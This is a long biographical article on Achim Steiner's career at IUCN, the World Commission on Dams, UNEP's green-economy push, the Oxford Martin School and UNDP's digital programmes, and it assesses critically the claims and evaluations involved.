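# The career of Achim Steiner, from IUCN and UNEP to UNDP, and how AI entered it

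## Who is Achim Steiner, and how did he come to lead IUCN?

Achim Steiner (born 17 May 1961) is a Brazilian and German development economist who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) from 2006 to 2016 and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) from 2017 to 2025. He has been a Senior Fellow at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School since January 2026, according to the school's profile *Achim Steiner*. His views on artificial intelligence are of interest because UNDP works in about 170 countries and territories, including many where the worry is more that most people will have no access to AI than that it will do too much.

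### The institutions he led

Before his UN posts, Steiner was Director General of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) from 2001 to 2006. IUCN is independent of the UN. Its members include governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and its Council chooses the Director General. UNEP, the UN's environmental body, is based in Nairobi. The UN Secretary-General nominates its Executive Director, and the General Assembly elects the nominee. UNDP is the UN's largest development agency. The Secretary-General appoints its Administrator after consulting its executive board, and the General Assembly confirms the appointment.

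These heads' freedom depends a good deal on the kind of funding their agencies receive. Core funding comes without conditions on its use, while earmarked funding is tied to a project or theme the donor has picked. An agency funded mainly by earmarked money can grow quite large without its head gaining much say over what it does.

### Education and first posts

Steiner's parents were German farmers who had studied tropical agriculture and moved to southern Brazil to breed grain varieties. He spent his first eight years on a farm in Rio Grande do Sul and the next two in the state capital, Porto Alegre, before the family moved to rural Lower Saxony. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Worcester College, Oxford, and graduated in 1983. He earned a master's degree from the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London in 1985, then took a course at the German Development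 Institute in Berlin and, much later, an executive programme at Harvard.

Between Oxford and SOAS, Steiner spent a year volunteering with a Gandhian NGO in southern India. He told a United Nations podcast that his development economics was at first "totally irrelevant" to people struggling over land rights and caste, and that he went back to university for that reason.

Biographies differ on when Steiner's career proper began, and some date it to 1989. According to the CV in the World Economic Forum's *Achim Steiner*, the fullest dated record, he joined GTZ, the German agency for technical cooperation (now GIZ), in 1986. He worked for two years as a technical adviser in Pakistan and Germany, then for three in the agency's strategy and policy office. In Pakistan he was posted among the Pathans in what was then the North-West Frontier Province. By his account, they expected a foreign adviser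 to listen first and then decide with them what needed doing.

Steiner also came across IUCN in Pakistan. He said in the United Nations interview that by the 1990s IUCN had overtaken the development agencies in thinking about environment and development together. He left traditional development work in 1991 to join IUCN's Southern Africa programme in Harare, under the Zambian environmental diplomat India Musokotwane. There he found what he calls the central theme of his working life, the "supposed competition between ecology and economy", which he regards as a myth.

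In 1995 he moved to IUCN's policy unit in Washington. In 1998 GTZ sent him to Vietnam as chief technical adviser to the Mekong River Commission, an intergovernmental body for the shared river. He left soon after because an organization he had helped to start in Washington needed a chief executive.

### The World Commission on Dams

By the 1990s, large dams were among the most bitterly contested subjects in development. The World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000) estimated that there were more than 45,000 of them, representing a total investment of over $2 trillion, and that they had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. Protest had made the World Bank, the main public lender to poor countries, very wary of financing more. John Briscoe wrote in *Overreach and Response* (2010) that the Bank's lending for hydropower fell by 90% over the decade. He was the Bank's senior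 water adviser and is a hostile source on most of what follows, but the commission's supporters give much the same account of this point.

In 1996 the World Bank reviewed dams it had funded. Critics dismissed the review as partial and inadequate, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000), and the Bank asked IUCN to help with something more credible. In April 1997 the two organisations brought together 39 people in Gland, Switzerland, including engineers, manufacturers, officials and some of the most determined opponents of dams. Steiner was one of the main organisers. The Bank had wanted to discuss a second phase of its own study, but the participants called for an independent commission to review how well large dams had served development and propose standards for future ones.

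The World Commission on Dams nearly failed over the choice of its commissioners. Dubash, Dupar and colleagues (2001), who followed the process as it happened, described the selection as "protracted, bitter, and partisan" in *A Watershed in Global Governance?*. A working group of World Bank and IUCN staff chose Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, as chair. His approval of a large dam reassured industry, and his past as an anti-apartheid activist reassured campaigners. NGOs then rejected the group's first list of ten commissioners as "an insult" because it included no representative of displaced communities and no active campaigner. Asmal threatened to resign. The working group finally admitted representatives of the rival interests, and in January 1998, three months late, the enlarged group agreed on twelve names. The main addition was Medha Patkar, who led the movement against dams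 on India's Narmada river. She served alongside Göran Lindahl, chief executive of the engineering company ABB.

Steiner had won Asmal's trust while running the preparatory work, before he left for Vietnam. He came back as Secretary-General, in charge of the staff in Cape Town. Asmal insisted on a single research programme because he thought nothing else would rise above the partisanship of the debate, and so the secretariat came to frame much of what the commissioners considered. Some commissioners had wanted to run separate programmes and meet now and then to combine the results, which would have needed only a small office and might have made Steiner's job purely administrative. Campaigners complained that too many of the secretariat's staff came from development agencies, and industry complained that too many came from IUCN. Dubash and colleagues found some truth in both complaints, and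 noted that only two of the ten senior advisers were women.

The commissioners served in a personal capacity and consulted a forum of 68 organisations. They accepted only money without conditions. Governments and multilateral agencies supplied 88% of the budget of just under $10 million. UNEP was the largest single contributor, at about $1.4 million.

#### What the commission found

The commissioners worked for two and a half years. They ordered detailed studies of eight dams, country studies of India and China, a survey of 125 more dams and 17 thematic reviews. They also heard 1,400 people at four regional consultations. Their report came out in London on 16 November 2000, and Steiner signed it along with the others.

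Its central judgement was that dams had brought considerable benefits, but that in too many cases the harm done had been unacceptable and often unnecessary. Dams supplied 19% of the world's electricity, and 30–40% of irrigated land relied on them. But large dams tended to finish late and over budget. Irrigation dams typically missed their physical targets and did not recover their costs, while hydropower dams came closer to their generation targets but still tended to fall short. Effects on rivers and their wildlife were more often bad than good. The people harmed, who were frequently poor or indigenous, often did not receive the water and power.

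That last finding led the World Commission on Dams to reject the usual way of deciding, in which planners add up costs and benefits and build if the benefits are greater. A dam can pass that test even if it ruins a minority of people. Asmal argued at a briefing the next day that the most vulnerable usually suffered in such trade-offs, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Chairman, World Commission on Dams* (2000).

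The commissioners proposed an approach based on rights and risks. Planners would identify whose rights a project affected and who would bear risks they had not chosen. Those people would then take part in negotiations leading to binding agreements on matters such as resettlement and a share of the benefits. All this would follow an open comparison of alternatives, and a dam would be designed only if it was the preferred way to meet a demonstrated need. The standard for indigenous and tribal peoples was "free, prior and informed consent", while the standard for everyone else affected was the looser "demonstrable acceptance". The report set out five core values, seven strategic priorities and 26 practical guidelines.

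Steiner presented the findings on performance at the launch. *A milestone or a millstone*, in Water Power Magazine, reports that he attributed the anger over the subject to the fact that many dams in the 1990s had not met even the most basic guidelines that engineers' associations and the World Bank already had. This suggests he saw poor compliance as much of a problem as missing rules.

#### Who accepted it

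Early reactions to the report were more favorable than one might expect. ENR's *Dam Commission's Report Draws Broad Support* found that contractors and engineers, as well as activists, welcomed the call for openness. IUCN and most international NGOs endorsed the report, the World Health Organization praised it, and the African Development Bank said it would include the recommendations in its own guidelines. The Swedish construction company Skanska promised to try to follow them. A minority of campaigners thought the commission had been too lenient because it blamed bad planning for harm that they believed no planning could prevent.

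The professional associations soon turned against it. Varma, president of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), objected that the conclusions rested on a very limited database. NS Energy's *Universally unapplicable* reported the engineers' argument that only eight dams had received an in-depth review and that most of those were over thirty years old. This is a fair point about how far the figures generalise, and the commissioners had already conceded part of it. They said that they had looked at about 1,000 dams with varying intensity and that their data should not count as a final verdict. The objection has less force against the finding about who is harmed and who benefits, because that finding does not depend on an exact average.

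The governments that were building dams mattered more. China had already withdrawn its commissioner. India declared the guidelines unacceptable, Ethiopia and Nepal rejected them, and Brazil warned that treating them as binding would paralyse the financing of new dams. After consulting borrowers, the World Bank accepted the values and priorities in its 2003 water strategy but declined to comply with the 26 guidelines. It argued that prior consent amounted to a veto over the state, that lenders should not withdraw from countries not yet negotiating with their neighbours over shared rivers, and that repeated rounds of negotiation would stop almost any dam.

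Briscoe, the strategy's principal author, went further and partly blamed Steiner. He had expected the Secretary-General, "a person of great capability", to play a moderating role. In his account, Steiner was instead one of the "veterans" who knew that development banks treat the words "comply with guidelines" as an absolute obligation, while the more innocent commissioners, including Asmal, thought the guidelines they were signing were just good advice. Briscoe also complained that the forum never saw a draft.

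Asmal replied at once, "Our guidelines offer guidance – not a regulatory framework." The report's text partly supports both men. It describes itself as a starting point for discussion, not a blueprint, yet it makes "ensuring compliance" a strategic priority, and NGOs did press the banks to comply with every guideline. In AlterNet's *Damming the World Bank* (2005), another defender accused the Bank of abandoning its own creation. AlterNet's *How We Lost Our Best Opportunity to Ensure Safer Dams* (2010) dismissed the hydropower industry's rival protocol as non-binding and without any rights for displaced people. When critics charged that rich countries were imposing rules they had never followed, Dubash and colleagues replied that half the commissioners came from the South, as did many of the movements that had demanded the review.

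None of these sources is quite neutral. Briscoe was defending his own policy. Dubash and colleagues called their assessment independent, but one of the institutes behind it had a seat on the forum, and Steiner was among those who commented informally on the text. Still, they largely agree on the facts. Governments had a small role in designing the commission, and campaigners would probably have walked out if governments had been given a larger one. Briscoe thought groups answerable to nobody had usurped the role of accountable states, while Dubash and colleagues saw a trade-off without which there would have been no room for NGOs at all. The arrangement that made it possible for Patkar and Lindahl to agree also meant that the governments expected to carry out the agreement had never agreed to anything. There is little doubt that Steiner helped bring the agreement about. Patrick McCully, a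 leading anti-dam campaigner whom Briscoe quotes, called Steiner's diplomatic skills "vital" in keeping most participants satisfied most of the time.

### Director General of IUCN

The commission dissolved itself when it published its report, which IUCN took up more readily than the World Bank did. In February 2001 IUCN's Council decided to set up a task force on how to put the recommendations into practice. Later that month IUCN announced that its Water & Nature Initiative, a programme on managing rivers and their ecosystems, would adopt the commission's decision-making framework and some of its recommendations. It then named Steiner as its next Director General. Dubash and colleagues interpreted the appointment as confirming IUCN's role in promoting the report.

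He was an obvious candidate in other ways too. He had already spent seven years on IUCN's staff, in Harare and Washington, and at the commission he had just kept a dam builder and a hunger striker working on the same document. IUCN brings together some of the same parties, but it also has governments as members, which the commission did not.

Steiner held the post until 2006, when he moved to UNEP. That year, as Briscoe noted with some exasperation, Steiner was still pointing out that the European Union required hydropower projects to reflect the dams commission's criteria and guidelines if they were to earn carbon credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme of the Kyoto climate treaty.

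## What did Steiner change at UNEP, and what did the year at Oxford add?

UNEP needed a new head in 2006 because Klaus Töpfer, a former German environment minister who had run it since 1998, did not want another term. Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked governments for nominations in December 2005, and in March 2006 the United Nations published a shortlist of five: Steiner; Børge Brende, a former environment minister of Norway; Carlos Manuel Rodríguez, Costa Rica's environment minister; Shafqat Kakakhel, Töpfer's deputy; and Rajendra Pachauri, who headed an energy research institute in India. The criteria included diplomatic and fund-raising skills and the "flexibility and vision" to work in an environmental system that was still changing.

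Annan nominated Steiner in a UN note dated 13 March, and the General Assembly elected him three days later for a four-year term starting on 15 June. IISD (2014), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, records a second four-year term from 2010 and a final two-year extension to June 2016.

### The prize jury

At the end of April 2006 the Financial Times reported that Steiner had recently sat on the jury of the Zayed Prize, an environmental award from the United Arab Emirates. The jury had given Annan $500,000. According to The New York Sun's *After Awarding Annan $500,000, German Is Given Top U.N. Post*, the UN acknowledged that Steiner was added to the list of candidates for the UNEP post after the award.

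Annan's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, faced a hostile press on 1 May. According to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Offices of the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2006), he said that the prize had no bearing on the appointment, that officials had known all the facts, and that Steiner was the best person for the job. He did not believe that any government had nominated Steiner, and said Steiner had come to the UN's attention through "discussions with the environmental community". Reporters repeatedly asked who had suggested Steiner, but he would not say. Leopold's Reuters report, *UN Denies Conflict in Appointing Environment Chief*, noted that he also did not answer when asked whether it was Mark Malloch Brown, Annan's deputy. Annan had planned to use the prize money for a foundation of his own. A week after the briefing, he gave it to relief work in Darfur instead, as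 the United Nations' *Secretary-General Contributes $500,000 Zayed Prize to UN Relief Effort in Darfur* (2006) announced.

None of these reports contains evidence of a bargain. Steiner was one of eleven jurors, and the chairman, Töpfer, was in a more awkward position because he worked for Annan. Still, the UN had advertised a new, more open way of filling senior posts, and it could not or would not explain how the winner got onto the list. The New York Sun mentioned that some Africans had expected the job to go to an African, and a Greenpeace adviser guessed that Annan had needed to win over some developing countries. Steiner would soon need their support for his main programme.

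### The argument for a green economy

Since his years in southern Africa, Steiner had called the competition between ecology and economy a myth. UNEP's *Towards a Green Economy* (2011) tried to show this with numbers. The economist Pavan Sukhdev led the work on the summary for policymakers, and Steiner wrote the foreword. They intended the report as UNEP's contribution to Rio+20, the UN conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, twenty years after the Earth Summit there.

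UNEP started from what it called a gross misallocation of capital. For two decades investors had put far more money into property, fossil fuels and complicated financial assets than into renewable energy, public transport or the protection of soil, water and forests. This was partly because market prices left out most environmental damage, and partly because governments subsidised fossil fuels, by more than $650 billion in 2008. An economy depends on fish, timber, water and soil, which UNEP called natural capital, and if it uses these up, growth will eventually slow. It should therefore be possible to move investment towards natural capital and end up richer.

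This argument still called for growth, but of a different kind. At the launch Steiner pointed to the 2.5 billion people living on less than $2 a day and said that "we must continue to develop and grow our economies", as Mongabay's *2% GDP could turn global economy green* (2011) reported.

#### What UNEP modelled

UNEP asked what would happen if the world invested an extra 2% of its GDP in ten sectors every year until 2050. In 2011 that was about $1.3 trillion. Energy supply would get the most ($362 billion), followed by transport ($194 billion), then buildings and tourism ($134 billion each). Agriculture, fisheries, waste and water would get $108 billion each, industry $76 billion and forestry $15 billion.

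Andrea Bassi of the Millennium Institute did the modelling with a simulation called Threshold 21. Most economic models explain output by labour and physical capital. Threshold 21 adds stocks of natural resources, so that a fishing fleet, for example, produces less as the fish run out. Bassi calibrated it to reproduce the years 1970–2010 and then ran it forward twice. Both runs included the additional 2% of investment, but the business-as-usual run allocated it according to existing trends, so the difference between their results comes from where the money goes.

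| Green scenario compared with business as usual | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −0.8% | −0.4% | +2.7% | +15.7% |
| Total employment | +0.6% | −0.6% | −1.5% | +0.6% |
| Primary energy demand | −3.1% | −9.1% | −19.6% | −39.8% |
| Water demand | −3.7% | −7.2% | −13.2% | −21.6% |
| Forest land | +1.4% | +3.2% | +7.9% | +21.0% |
| Ecological footprint relative to what nature can regenerate | −7.5% | −12.5% | −21.5% | −47.9% |

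So the world would give up a little growth for about a decade and gain much more later. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from energy would fall from about 30 billion tonnes to 20 billion by 2050. UNEP thought that this, along with carbon stored by better farming, would give a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 2°C.

UNEP was cautious in one respect, because it left climate damage out of the business-as-usual run, which probably made business as usual look better than it would be. But the results partly follow from the model's design. If scarce resources hold back growth in a model, investment that relieves the scarcity will speed growth up. It is reasonable to assume that scarcity holds back growth, but the simulation mostly works out the consequences of that assumption and provides little evidence for it.

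The figures on jobs are weaker than UNEP's summary suggested. In one heading, UNEP wrote that a green economy "creates jobs", which was true of several sectors, but total employment in 2030 was projected to be 1.5% lower than under business as usual, a difference of roughly 63 million jobs. The plan for fisheries involved halving the world's fishing effort, and UNEP acknowledged that many people would need help while stocks recovered.

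In the model's green scenario, the world also still exceeds its environmental limits in 2050. Humanity uses about 1.16 times what nature can regenerate, down from about 1.5 times in 2011, in an economy almost three times as large. Mongabay wrote that the investments would cut humanity's ecological footprint nearly in half by 2050, but that figure compares the green scenario with business as usual in the same year.

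By design, Bassi's model also left out trade and the question of who would provide the money. UNEP acknowledged this and said the simulation did not describe any particular country's prospects. But developing countries most wanted to discuss trade and money.

### Objections from governments and campaigners

Governments debated the green economy at the General Assembly in June 2011. Argentina, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, insisted that it must not become a condition for aid or an excuse to restrict trade, according to the United Nations' *'Greening' World's Economies Debated as Viable Pathway to Development Destination* (2011). Pakistan's delegate feared "green trade protectionism", in which rich countries would keep out goods that failed to meet their environmental standards. Cuba wanted the world's consumption patterns to change first,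 and Mexico wanted rich countries to hand over clean technology. The European Union was much keener and said that lasting growth would be impossible without greening.

UNEP agreed with much of this. It said in its report that developing countries must be free to move at their own speed, and that rich countries should begin to deliver the climate finance they had promised, which was meant to reach $100 billion a year by 2020. Steiner added in the foreword that the idea suited both state-led and market-led economies and did not replace sustainable development. But UNEP controlled neither the money nor access to markets, so it could not give the assurances the G77 wanted.

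On 14 June 2012, a week before the summit, the G77 suspended negotiations on the green economy until it saw progress on finance and technology. Rafalowicz's account for the campaigning Third World Network, *Progress on means of implementation first*, blamed developed countries for diluting their own commitments while pressing others for new ones. At the summit, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, called the green economy "a new colonialism" that would turn the South into poor forest rangers for the North, according to AFP's *World leaders weigh 'green' economy at Rio summit* (2012). But Carnegie Council's *Fair Ideas for Saving the Planet* found strong interest in the green economy among African governments, while many Latin American ones rejected what they saw as turning nature into a commodity.

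Campaigners made a related objection to Steiner in person at the People's Summit, the activists' gathering on the other side of Rio. IPS's *UN, People's Summit Clash over Green Economy* (2012) described the "acrid debate" there. Steiner agreed with the audience that the dominant economic model had treated the planet as a mine, but they disagreed about the effects of putting a value on nature. Larissa Packer of the Brazilian group Terra de Direitos thought it would create a financial bubble, since natural resources would become more valuable the more people destroyed them. Steiner replied that governments that understood the value of the Amazon would not sell it, but would pass laws to protect it and put more land under the management of indigenous peoples.

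That was a fair account of what he hoped for, but it left out part of what UNEP had proposed. The report recommended tradable permits as well as a lot of regulation, and described payments for "environmental services", such as the carbon stored in forests, as promising. Steiner had defended such payments a month earlier, when Jena (2012), in *Q&A*, asked him about the danger that poor countries might lose forests to their creditors. He accepted some risk, but compared the objection to refusing to introduce money because people could use it for corruption. He also asked why anyone should draw an "imaginary line" around nature when people sell their labour.

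Pablo Solón, a former Bolivian ambassador to the UN, had a more basic complaint, that growth could not go on forever and the answer was to redistribute wealth. Steiner told him that raising his voice did not make him right. But Solón's objection was stronger than that reply allowed, because Steiner had admitted to Jena that since 1992 the attempt to separate growth from resource use and pollution "has not succeeded". UNEP's case depended on that attempt succeeding in future, and in its own projection for 2050 humanity was still using more than nature could replace.

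The summit's final declaration included the green economy, but in a much weaker form. In it, governments "acknowledge" that a mix of measures "could promote" a green economy. The Third World Network (TWN) listed the conditions governments attached, which included respect for national sovereignty over natural resources and attention to the needs of developing countries. The declaration let each government decide whether to act and how.

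### A council of 58 becomes an assembly of 193

Rio+20 changed UNEP more than it changed economic policy. When the General Assembly created UNEP after the Stockholm environment conference of 1972, it put a Governing Council of 58 elected member states in charge, so most countries had no seat at any given time. UNEP was also only a programme subordinate to the General Assembly, not a specialized agency such as the World Health Organization, which has its own founding treaty, members and budget.

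Some governments wanted UNEP to have that status. In a briefing on UN environmental reform, Kostakos writes that 46 states meeting in Paris in February 2007 called for UNEP to become a "fully fledged" member of the UN system. Later talks, which UNEP's own council started, produced five options, ranging from improving UNEP as it stood to creating a specialized agency or a world environment organisation.

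Negotiators settled the matter in informal talks just before the summit. According to Stakeholder Forum's *UNEP Building a New Governance Model for Environmental Sustainability* (2013), it gradually became clear that the conference would not agree to a specialized agency and that small improvements would not satisfy those who wanted one. The compromise was paragraph 88 of the declaration, which promised to "strengthen and upgrade" UNEP.

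Several steps followed:

- In December 2012 the UN General Assembly opened the Governing Council to every member state and confirmed Nairobi as UNEP's headquarters.
- In February 2013 the council met for the first time with all 193 states as members. UNEP (2013) reported that ministers also backed more money from the UN's regular budget.
- In March 2013 the General Assembly renamed the council the UN Environment Assembly, on the council's own recommendation.
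- In 2014 the Environment Assembly held its first session.

Steiner called the December decision a "watershed moment" that gave all governments an equal voice, in UN News' *World governments agree to boost global status of UN environmental agency*. Small states no longer had to win an election to take part, and decisions made by all states would be harder to dismiss as the work of a few. Regular-budget money was also useful to an executive director, for the same reason that core funding is. But UNEP remained a programme of the General Assembly, without an agency's independence.

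Steiner's own part in this is harder to judge. The Oxford Martin School's profile credits him with leading UNEP through the reform. But governments negotiated the text, and some had been demanding more since before his first year in Nairobi ended. He had a better claim to the green economy programme, which came from his own staff and carried his name.

### Digital technology, and the move to Oxford

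Steiner's agenda at UNEP shows little sign of digital technology. The technologies UNEP promoted in 2011 were mainly renewable energy, efficient buildings, cleaner transport and recycling. That December he attended the Eye on Earth Summit, a conference on access to environmental data, where SciDev.Net interviewed him for *Q&A* (2011) about what he expected from Rio+20. He began with the turmoil in the world economy.

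On 1 September 2016, Steiner became director of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the University of Oxford. James Martin founded the school in 2005 to apply science and technology to the problems of the 21st century. The university's vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, chaired the panel that chose Steiner, and the panel's outside advisers included the astronomer Martin Rees and the climate economist Nicholas Stern. On his first day, Steiner described the job as connecting advances in science and technology with people who could use them (Oxford Martin School, 2016).

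The school's researchers worked on subjects including food security, climate change, inequality and the future of work. As director, Steiner hosted public talks. Oxford Talks, the university's events listing, shows him introducing the economist Branko Milanovic on global inequality in October and Craig Holmes on "Skills, education and work in the digital age" in November.

His own inaugural lecture that winter, summarised in Oxford Martin School's *To reach a green economy* (2016), was mostly about the green economy. He said that the rules of globalisation no longer matched the political and cultural choices of too many people, and he called GDP a "deeply flawed yardstick" for progress. He also said that a green economy would have to provide jobs as workplaces became more automated, which UNEP's report had not stressed. Automation entered his thinking here as a problem for an argument he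 was already making, and given the employment figures in UNEP's own model, it was a real problem.

He stayed less than a year. In April 2017 the General Assembly confirmed him as head of UNDP. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School Director to lead UN Development Programme*, he said his time at the school had taught him how much research could contribute to questions such as the future of work, epidemics and "the implications of emerging digital technologies and artificial intelligence". This seems to be one of his first public references to AI, and he did not say what he thought the implications were.

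## How did Steiner run UNDP, and how did it turn to digital technology?

Steiner started work as Administrator in June 2017, two months after his confirmation. UN Lesotho, the UN's team in that country, announced the start of his four-year term that month. He marked the start of his second term on 17 June 2021 in *UNDP Administrator Achim Steiner begins second term* (2021).

UNDP was a big agency with little money it could spend as it chose. Devex's *UNDP's new plan is not a cure-all, says Steiner* put its staff at nearly 17,000 and its 2017 income at close to $5 billion. But Steiner recalled in his farewell address, UNDP's *Annual Session of the Executive Board 2025* (2025), that core funding had almost halved in ten years, from about $1.1 billion in 2007 to $612 million. The decline had begun much earlier. In *If Switzerland takes a step back, its influence will lessen*, an interview with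 Ebneter, Fähndrich and Missbach (2024), he said that half of UNDP's funding came without conditions in 1990, compared with 11% by 2024.

UNDP was also about to lose one of its main roles, running the UN's resident coordinator system. Resident coordinators get the UN's agencies to work together in most developing countries, and they had usually headed the local UNDP office as well. The General Assembly separated the two jobs, and the new system started in January 2019. In *UNDP administrator on reforms, staffing, and the agency's future* (Saldinger, 2019), Steiner said that UNDP had to recruit 130 new country leaders as a result. He said UNDP also took 4,000 legal, financial and administrative steps in 131 countries to set up the new system, and put almost $80 million of core funding towards the coordinators' costs. Core funding was UNDP's scarcest money, and some of it was now paying for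 a system that UNDP no longer ran.

UNDP got the role of "integrator" in place of coordination. The new role meant helping governments tackle connected problems, such as poverty and climate change, together. The UNDP Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the UNDP Strategic Plan, 2022–2025* (2025) described this role as still unclear.

Steiner blamed UNDP's slowness more on its rules than on its people. He told Saldinger that the bureaucracy lay in administrative procedures and funding agreements. Cutting redundant paperwork had saved each programme manager an average of 33 days a year, he said, though he was still checking that figure. He did not want UNDP to imitate a start-up. Donors funded it partly to work in places where they could not operate themselves, he said, and expected it to account for the money properly.

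### An "analog institution"

In June 2025 Steiner told UNDP's executive board that it had been "an analog institution" when many developing countries were already moving into the digital age, according to the automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). This was probably truer of headquarters than of the country offices. In an evaluation of its work on digital public services, UNDP (2023) found that it had supported such services for more than two decades, since well before its strategic plans mentioned digital transformation. Country offices spent $233 million on these projects in 2017, when Steiner had just arrived. Meanwhile, staff were still using what he called "Filofax and Rolodexes" to find colleagues with the expertise they needed.

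Steiner had shown some interest in digital technology from the start. When Devex asked about his first strategic plan in 2017, he wondered what a digital economy might offer Africa, where he expected another billion people within 30 to 40 years. From 2018 he co-chaired a UN task force on using digital technology to help pay for the SDGs.

UNDP launched its first digital strategy in 2019. It was meant to improve how UNDP ran, through better data and software, and to prepare staff to advise governments whose economies were going digital. A new Chief Digital Office offered expertise and training to the country offices. UNDP added a data strategy in 2021 and a second digital strategy for 2022–2025. Its strategic plan for those years made digitalisation one of three "enablers", along with innovation and development finance, so staff had to consider digital technology in every project.

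The pandemic may have done as much as the strategies to turn UNDP to digital technology. UNDP's spending on digital public services almost doubled from $337 million in 2020 to $644 million in 2021, as governments that could not open their offices looked for other ways to pay benefits and hold court hearings. Spending fell to $356 million in 2022, still more than in 2019.

### The Accelerator Labs

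The Accelerator Labs were the most unusual part of the programme for a UN agency. Each lab is a team attached to a UNDP country office that looks for solutions local people have already found, tests them in small experiments, and seeks partners to expand the ones that work. In a normal development project, the agency and the government first agree on a solution, and a donor pays for it. The staff then have to deliver the solution in the project document, even if they learn that something else would work better.

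Steiner credited the idea to country teams he had met on his travels. He told Saldinger that they were starting labs "almost as an act of desperation", because the usual way of managing projects gave them no freedom. Germany and Qatar helped pay for the launch in 2019. The original plan was for about 60 labs, but the network grew to 91, covering 115 countries, according to UNDP's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). During the pandemic the labs worked on robots for treatment centres in Kenya and Rwanda and on 3D-printed protective equipment. In Ghana and Nigeria they helped start a $25 million partnership with the Mastercard Foundation to support 10,000 young innovators.

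In his farewell address Steiner said that the labs had found more than 6,000 solutions and that some 70% of their experiments had "gone to scale". That would be a remarkably high success rate for experiments, and it is hard to reconcile with UNDP's own evaluations. In 2023 UNDP's evaluators wrote that many of the labs' activities were still small and isolated, and suggested that UNDP consider having fewer labs with more resources. In 2025 the UNDP Independent Evaluation Office found that the labs had encouraged local experiments, as intended, but that they were weakly integrated into country programmes and their funding was uncertain. Steiner did not define "scale" in the address, so he may have meant something more modest than the evaluators did.

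*UNDP Accelerator Labs Partnership Perception Analysis* (2025), from Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA), found that 84% of the partners who answered a survey had a very favourable opinion of the labs. But there were only 306 responses for 91 labs, all from people who had already chosen to work with them.

### Readiness assessments and shared systems

UNDP's digital readiness assessments are more conventional. UNDP and a government identify what the country lacks and what it already has, then use the gaps to decide which policies and investments to prioritize. A related tool, the Digital Development Compass, scores countries on seven components: strategy, foundations, people, regulation, business, government and infrastructure. A country may score well on one component and badly on another, so a single ranking would not help a minister much in deciding how to spend a limited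 budget.

By 2025 UNDP had carried out assessments in more than 40 countries. In Trinidad and Tobago the assessment developed into a national strategy, which secured $8.2 million in public investment.

Steiner's favourite example of a small start was Mauritius, where UNDP put $25,000 of core funding into an electronic health project that led to a $4.4 million national system, or $176 for every dollar UNDP put in. The example shows why he cared so much about core funding, which country offices can use to try something before any donor has asked for it. It doesn't show the usual return, because people pick their best cases for a farewell address, and the $4.4 million is the size of the system rather than its benefit to patients.

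A lot of UNDP's digital work went into digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services depend. These systems appeal to governments because they can be reused. A good civil registry, for example, can supply data for digital identity cards, the electoral roll and lists of people entitled to benefits. UNDP worked on all of these. Its evaluators found that linking electoral and civil registries had stopped people from voting twice. They also praised eVIN, a UNDP-supported Indian system that tracks vaccine supplies in real time so that clinics are less likely to run out. Several other countries have since copied it.

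Linked registries also make it easier for a government to learn a great deal about one person. The evaluators wrote that UNDP had not addressed data security in its support, and that during the pandemic it had often helped courts go online without enough attention to litigants' privacy. Some people avoided digital services for this reason, even in digitally advanced countries. UNDP had by then issued a governance framework for digital identity, and it later launched a universal framework of safeguards for digital public infrastructure with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The work on safeguards was welcome, but it came after UNDP had spent years helping to build these systems, and governments can choose whether to apply it.

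### What the results measure

In June 2025 Steiner reported that 70% of UNDP's projects had a digital component. In 2024, he said, UNDP had helped 70 countries design digital strategies and deployed digital solutions that reached more than 200 million people. It had delivered $4.8 billion of programmes that year. In its review for the board, UNDP (2025) went further and claimed to have "led digital transformation in 120 countries".

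Steiner said that UNDP's delivery, the monetary value of the work it carried out, had grown to $4.8 billion. But UNDP's income was already close to $5 billion in 2017, so the agency does not seem to have become much bigger under him, though the comparison is rough because income and delivery are different measures. He also said that 92 cents of every dollar now went to programmes, up from 88 cents in 2018. That is a real gain in efficiency, but it does not measure whether the programmes succeeded.

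The 70% figure measures how common digital technology had become in UNDP's projects, not how big the digital component was or whether it did any good. UNDP's evaluators counted only projects to digitise public services, which made up 6.2% of UNDP's spending from 2014 to 2022. They found that the uptake of online services was often low, partly because officials had designed them around the needs of government, and that countries generally lacked good ways of tracking who used them. It is therefore hard to know how much being "reached" changed the lives of the 200 million people.

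Some of the other totals have the same problem. UNDP counted 816 million registered voters in elections it had supported and $867 billion of investment that it had "helped promote". Steiner told the board that the investment figure did not mean the money had gone through UNDP.

The evaluation of UNDP's digital work in public services drew on 15 country studies and input from 410 people, most of them outside UNDP, and concluded that UNDP had played a "crucial role" in digital public infrastructure. The best results came in middle-income countries whose governments were already carrying out wider reforms. In the poorest countries, many projects stalled at the demonstration stage for lack of money, connectivity or follow-up, and the digital divide widened in Africa and the Pacific. This is a serious weakness because UNDP sends 80% of its core programme money to the least developed countries.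 UNDP could hardly have closed the divide alone, but a strategy that works best where governments are already capable will do little to narrow it.

Donors reached a similar verdict on UNDP as a whole. MOPAN (2026), a network of governments that assesses international organisations, judged that UNDP had become stronger and more capable. UNDP met over 90% of its targets on average between 2022 and 2024, but most of these were for outputs, the things a project directly produces. MOPAN rated UNDP "unsatisfactory" for efficiency, for the sustainability of its results and for results-based management, because its reporting did not allow a systematic view of longer-term effects. MOPAN's *Closing the UN Mandate-Results Gap* found that seven of the 15 UN bodies in its sample were rated unsatisfactory or worse for sustainability.

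The UN Board of Auditors had given UNDP clean opinions for 19 years running. This means that UNDP's accounts were in order, but an auditor can approve the accounts of a project that achieved nothing. UNDP acknowledged part of the difficulty in its own scorecard, the *2025 IRRF Supplementary* (2026), which marked both impact measurement and flexible funding red.

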